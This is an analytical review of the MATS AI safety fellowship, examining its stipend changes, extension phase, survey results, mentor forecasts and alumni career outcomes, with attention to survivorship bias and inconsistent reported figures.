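Neel Nanda's training may account for the other two. For the month before the Research Phase, 24 of his trainees each received a stipend of $4,800, rather than the $6,400 they would have received at the old rate. The lower rate saved another $38,400, enough for 2.4 stipends of $16,000, which brings the total to about 18. Both figures cover only stipends, so MATS could use the savings to add 18 scholars only if it also had money for their housing and office space.

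The survey behind the stipend cut has survivorship bias. It reached only past participants, so it missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. Staff acknowledged this, and also that alumni were answering with hindsight about how much the program had helped them. They replied that the same caveats would apply to any stipend. This is true, but it doesn't make the survey good evidence that a cut is safe. People with well-paid jobs are the most likely to be missing, and MATS wanted more experienced researchers and engineers.

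Even among alumni, 15% would have wanted more than the new rate, which would be nine people in a cohort of 60. Staff had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. Applications fell slightly and the share of students rose, but the mentors and the time of year had also changed, so neither change shows the effect of the stipend alone. The cut may still have been right, since MATS was turning away good applicants for lack of funds.

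### The extension

The extension kept the same basic design but grew from 25 scholars (26 according to the later extension report) to 36. In the extension after Summer 2023, 16 scholars worked in London, two in Berkeley and seven remotely. For the next extension, MATS expected about 20 in London, but about 16 went and about 16 worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. London suits many scholars from abroad because they can get a visa for up to six months of independent research there, while visits to the United States are typically limited to three months.

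MATS deliberately gave this phase little structure. Scholars could start late and set their own schedule, and many planned around conference deadlines. They met their mentors less often than in Berkeley. The main addition in spring 2024 was Research Management, provided to everyone by default by a two-person team in London. Staff also organized weekly short talks and a visit to Google DeepMind.

Scholars liked having time to finish what they had started, but some felt isolated and missed the energy of the main program. They found research managers more useful than in Berkeley, partly because mentors were less available. Less experienced scholars often didn't know what to ask a manager for. In one case, new scholars were extending a former scholar's project without knowing that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. No more than half the cohort answered either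 survey, so these findings may not reflect the experience of the others.

In response, staff considered more career coaching and a little more structure, such as soft deadlines and regular exchanges between scholars. The extension has since become longer. According to the staff member in London, participants who meet a minimum standard can now continue for 6 or 12 months.

### Which planned changes happened?

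MATS carried out most of the changes that are easy to verify, such as reducing the number of seminars. For several others, later documents show only that MATS did something in the same area. For example, later accounts of the research manager's job include career planning, and MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* includes guiding participants towards careers in AI safety. But neither the advertisement nor the London staff member's account shows whether MATS created the more formal process it had in mind for people leaving the program.

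The engineering tests are an exception, because MATS later checked whether they worked. MATS (2026), the unsigned analysis of the selection process, found that in three cohorts, test scores predicted admission but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of scholars. Some of this weak correlation is expected, because only admitted scholars were rated and most applicants with low scores were not admitted. The analysis still recommends dropping the tests or giving them less weight.

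| Report | Planned or proposed change | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Screen applicants for engineering skill | Done for 20% to 32% of each relevant mentor's applicants |
| Summer 2023 | Help mentors manage research | Done in Winter 2023-24 |
| Summer 2023 | Hold 12 to 16 seminars | Done: 12 |
| Summer 2023 | Possibly offer technical office hours | Unclear: the winter program had a workshop on research tools, but no known office hours |
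| Summer 2023 | Make important announcements clearer and earlier | No evidence found |
| Winter 2023-24 | Set up an advisory board for choosing mentors | Done by Winter 2024-25, with 12 advisors, according to *MATS mentor selection* |
| Winter 2023-24 | Reduce interpretability's share of the research | Done by Winter 2024-25 |
| Winter 2023-24 | Support governance mentors | Done, on a small scale: six mentors with eight scholars in Winter 2024-25 |
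| Winter 2023-24 | Test all applicants to streams that need engineers | Partly confirmed: MATS has scores from later cohorts, but no figures for how many applicants took the test |
| Winter 2023-24 | Hire three or four more research managers | Partly confirmed: the team grew enough to need senior managers, but the number hired for Summer 2024 is unknown |
| Winter 2023-24 | Make strategy discussions opt-in and improve the format | Format changed in Summer 2024, according to Filan; opt-in attendance unconfirmed |
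| Spring 2024 extension | Provide more career coaching and a formal process for leaving | Career planning is part of the manager's job; formal process unconfirmed |
| Spring 2024 extension | Add light structure, such as soft deadlines | No evidence found |

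## How did scholars fare, and how much can the surveys show?

Scholars were very pleased with both programs. At the end of the Research Phase, MATS asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend or colleague. The average was 8.9 out of 10 in the summer, with nobody below 6, and 9.2 in the winter.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars' likelihood of recommending MATS | 8.9/10 (NPS +69) | 9.2/10 (NPS +74) |
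| Scholars' rating of their mentor | 8.0/10 | 8.1/10 |
| Median gain in professional contacts | 4.5 | 5 |
| Knowledge of the field (breadth) | +1.75 points | +1.93 points |
| Technical skill (depth) | 7.2/10 for improvement | +1.53 points |
| Choosing research directions (taste) | 6.9/10 for improvement | +1.35 points |
| Explaining how the research would help | 5.9/10 for improvement | +1.25 points |
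| Publication record still an obstacle | 75% | Over 60% |

The rise from 8.9 to 9.2 doesn't mean much, since the cohorts contained different people. Scholars also gave these ratings after a couple of months of paid research with free housing and good company, before they knew where it would lead.

Scholars valued each other about as much as they valued their mentors. In the summer, 61% credited their mentor with at least half of what they got from MATS. In the winter, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part, and half of the others chose their peers. In a later survey of alumni from the first four programs, 82% called their peers a significant or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship. These results fit somewhat poorly with a theory of change built around scarce mentor time, though strong mentors may attract strong peers.

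Only the breadth question had the same form in both programs. For the other skills, summer scholars rated their improvement once, at the end, while winter scholars rated their ability at both the start and the end, which is a better method. Mentors tended to rate them higher than they rated their own work, which is some evidence that they weren't overrating themselves. But people also learn in ten weeks of a PhD or an engineering job, and a before-and-after question can't separate that ordinary progress from what MATS added.

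At the end of both the summer and winter programs, scholars named publication record as an obstacle to a safety career more often than any other. In the summer, more scholars named it at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues thought scholars might have realized they had underestimated some obstacles, or moved towards careers with different requirements. In the winter, fewer scholars named it at the end than at the start, which staff attributed to scholars concentrating on publishable projects.

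Funding became a less common worry during the summer program but a more common one during the winter program. The winter scholars had become much more confident about writing grant proposals, so difficulty writing them probably didn't cause the increase. Staff suggested that the worry grew because fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight after the program.

### Four summaries of the same mentor ratings

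At the end of Summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing. According to the report's summary, mentors gave 94% of scholars at least 7 out of 10.

Vaniver, a LessWrong commenter, asked what share of projects mentors had rated 9 or above. Vaniver argued that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result was closer to 6% of scholars failing than to 94% succeeding. MATS replied that 10 on this scale meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research stopped, and 5 meant "on the fence". Mentors had given 18% of projects a 10 and 28% a 9.

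The same ratings can appear as 94% at 7 or above, 46% at 9 or 10, a mean of 8.1, or a Net Promoter Score of +38. (These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the score is the share at 9 or 10 minus the share below 7, and 46 minus 6 is 40.) Someone who saw only the 94% would imagine a much more uniform success than someone who saw only the +38.

The fairest way to summarize the ratings depends on how mentors use the scale. One MATS mentor commented that he had given "a bunch of 7s and 8s" to people he was excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. The Net Promoter formula doesn't capture that excitement, because it counts 7s and 8s as neutral. A commenter who had objected to the summary said the mentor's comment changed their mind a bit and that 46% at 9 or 10 was a pretty good result. They still felt the summary was an attempt to oversell it, and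 suggested just reporting averages.

The winter summary did report the average, which was again 8.1, but the question had changed. A 5 now meant that the mentor "moderately" preferred the scholar to continue, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

Because of the exchange, MATS also added mentors' ratings of depth, breadth, taste and motivation to the summer report, having left them out to save space, and corrected a chart that had cut off scores of 10. Those top scores are arguably the most important, since MATS expects a few scholars to do most of the good.

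### Mentors' forecasts and the extension follow-up

Halfway through the winter program, MATS asked mentors what each scholar could probably achieve within a year "if they wanted to". MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 scholars in the Spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended, which is the closest thing to a check on such estimates.

| Achievement | Mentors' forecast for 56 scholars | Closest result among 18 extension scholars |
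|---|---|---|
| First-author paper at a top conference | 43 (77%) | About 43% or 57% had a paper accepted somewhere |
| Job offer from an AI lab's safety team | 23 (41%) | No clear case of anyone reaching a frontier lab as planned |
| Founding a safety research organization | 9 (16%) | One co-founder, of Decode Research |

Of the 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The report separately counts three people as unemployed. Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), and several had tried. One got a technical job at such a lab, but not in safety.

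The forecasts look much too optimistic compared with these results, especially about jobs, but the comparison is imperfect. Mentors were judging what scholars could do, so a scholar who preferred a PhD doesn't make their forecast wrong. The year also wasn't quite over, and half the extension scholars didn't respond.

The biggest problem is probably that the extension scholars were not representative of the cohort. The extension took 36 of the 63 winter scholars, and anyone a lab had hired straight after the main program would have had little reason to apply. The follow-up could therefore have missed the scholars whose mentors' forecasts had come true. A proper test would match each forecast with what that scholar went on to do, and MATS has not published one.

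A little evidence on papers supports the mentors. The unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process has figures for ten people whose latest program was Winter 2023-24 or its extension. Seven had a paper at a top conference by the third quarter of 2025. That is close to the mentors' 77%, but these ten chose to answer, had about six extra months, and didn't have to be first author.

The extension report also contradicts itself in two places:

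- **Papers.** According to the summary, 75% of scholars published their results in some form, and 57% of those got into a conference, which makes about 43% of scholars. Later in the report, 57% is the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. The first version seems likelier, because no whole number of people out of 18 comes to 57%, while 8 out of 14 does.
- **Jobs at safety organizations.** The summary has 6% of scholars at technical safety organizations, which is one person. The later text has about 17% at "established orgs", which is three. If the categories don't overlap, three is the better fit. Adding the six independent researchers, four PhD students, three unemployed people, one person in industry and one co-founder then accounts for all 18.

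Three unemployed people out of 18 is a small number to generalize from, and MATS pointed out that there are more would-be safety researchers than jobs. It still called these cases a partial failure to prepare scholars for leaving the program. At the end of the extension, many scholars had been worried about employment, citing labs that asked for three to five years of engineering experience and the instability of living on research grants.

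### The alumni survey

The 2024 survey by utilistrutil and colleagues covers a longer period and more people, drawing on alumni of the first four programs. Of the 72 alumni who replied (46% of those surveyed), 78% were working on alignment: 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29% were doing independent alignment research. The independent researchers could include both well-funded people with a clear agenda and people filling time between applications. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful.

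More than half of alumni didn't reply, which matters more than any detail of the questions. About 56 of the roughly 157 alumni (36%) confirmed that they were in alignment work. If all 85 non-respondents were too, the share would be 90%, so based on the survey alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

Neither extreme is plausible. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, but it would be strange if all 85 had left. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in alignment, the true share would be about 57%.

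Since MATS, 54% of the survey's respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. During or after the program, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post, which is a much lower bar than the conference papers in the mentors' forecasts.

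MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Since only 68% had published anything, this must be 78% of a smaller group, perhaps the 49 or so who had. Combining the two answers is a bigger weakness, because almost any participant could say "possibly", while "probably" is a substantial claim about what MATS caused. The other answers were more modest: 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% by one to six months, and 8% that it had made the quality much higher.

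Some of the strongest claims came from founders. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A founder of Timaeus, another research organization, wrote that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. If a few people account for most of the program's effect, answers like these could matter more than the averages. They are also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe whether the founders would have met and found funding without MATS.

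#### Capabilities work

MATS originally reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. It later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the five people it first counted had not finished the program before Winter 2023-24, so they were outside the survey's scope. Two more replied in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its data.

Adding those two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd correctly argued that this would be misleading, because other alumni had also replied late and MATS would be adding only the ones in capabilities.

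The job descriptions are more informative than the percentage. Two of the three people worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, at Anthropic, and one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which most people wouldn't call capabilities work.

A commenter asked how many alumni had gone to AI labs in any role. The survey can't show this. MATS said people on labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category, and some had chosen both. It said it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information, and would share the results separately.

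#### Negative answers

MATS asked survey respondents whether the program had made any of the outcomes worse. Many said no, and MATS published a selection of the other answers without saying how many there were in total.

Several were about what scholars might otherwise have done with their time. A former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job. Someone else said the research proposal and talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research. A PhD student's relationship with their supervisor had suffered slightly because the student left to work on something unrelated. One person probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that going into it was a good thing.

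The harshest answer came from someone who found the experience slightly negative overall. They said it had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. People with experiences like this seem especially likely to ignore an alumni survey.

### Judging the best research and people

A reader of the summer report asked which research outputs MATS considered most valuable and which scholars it was most excited about. These averages don't answer that. MATS wanted to wait until it could judge scholars' later careers, where it expected most of its impact. It added that good training and good output can conflict, since some mentors told scholars to worry less about output and change direction often to develop better taste.

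The reader, Akash, agreed that training people mattered more but thought early research was still a useful signal. If a whole cohort produced nothing original and useful, he would want to know why. He admitted that a scholar might look good only because their mentor had handed them a ready-made project. This difficulty is a reason to have experts read the work and ask who contributed what. Neither full retrospective includes such a review.

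### MATS's later figures

When MATS advertised its Summer 2026 program, it reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. It also reported more than 150 papers and an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for its latest program. It did not explain how it arrived at any of these numbers.

In a later call for applicants, MATS repeated the 80% and 10% figures, but only for alumni who had graduated before 2025. This restriction is sensible because recent graduates may still be in the extension or looking for work. The earlier advertisement lacked it, so readers would have applied the figures to all 446 participants it mentioned. It is also unclear whether the 80% is a share of all graduates or only of those MATS could trace. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the outside review that praised MATS for publishing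 reports, complained that the field's strongest numbers appear in its weakest documents, a description that fits MATS's recruitment posts better than its retrospectives.

An outside count found a similar percentage. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. His estimate doesn't depend on who answers a MATS survey, but it includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so. Clay used AI tools and his own judgment, had no formal definition of safety work, and called the results directional. He also estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Both estimates are for all nine fellowships together, so they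 don't show how MATS compares with the others.

No other MATS publication seems to confirm the 2025 alumni survey reported in the unsigned analysis, and its figures also need caution. The text gives the share of respondents at AI safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, but the table shows 83% to 100% in every cohort. The table also lists at least half of the respondents in every cohort, and all 18 in the most recent one, as being at a frontier lab. Those frontier lab figures are hard to reconcile with the extension follow-up or the number of jobs available, unless the category includes more than employment. The analysis also treats missing answers as "no", which would lower the publication and funding figures. Its warning about who tends to respond applies equally to the 2024 survey.

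### The missing comparison group

Even if 80% of alumni work in AI safety, that wouldn't show how many are there because of MATS, since mentors choose people who are already able and interested. When MATS asked scholars at the start of the winter program what they would most likely be doing otherwise, about 37% said alignment research, either on their own or with another mentor. MATS may have made these people better researchers, but it isn't solely responsible for their being in the field.

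The most useful comparison would be with people who narrowly missed a place. In Neel Nanda's winter stream, 20 trainees passed the same first screening and took the same course as the ten he chose for the Research Phase. Their careers would show roughly what happens to similar people without the main program. The ten would still have been somewhat stronger on average, and the comparison would not measure the effect of the course, since both groups took it. Even so, following up the 20 would reveal more about MATS's effect than another survey of people who got in.
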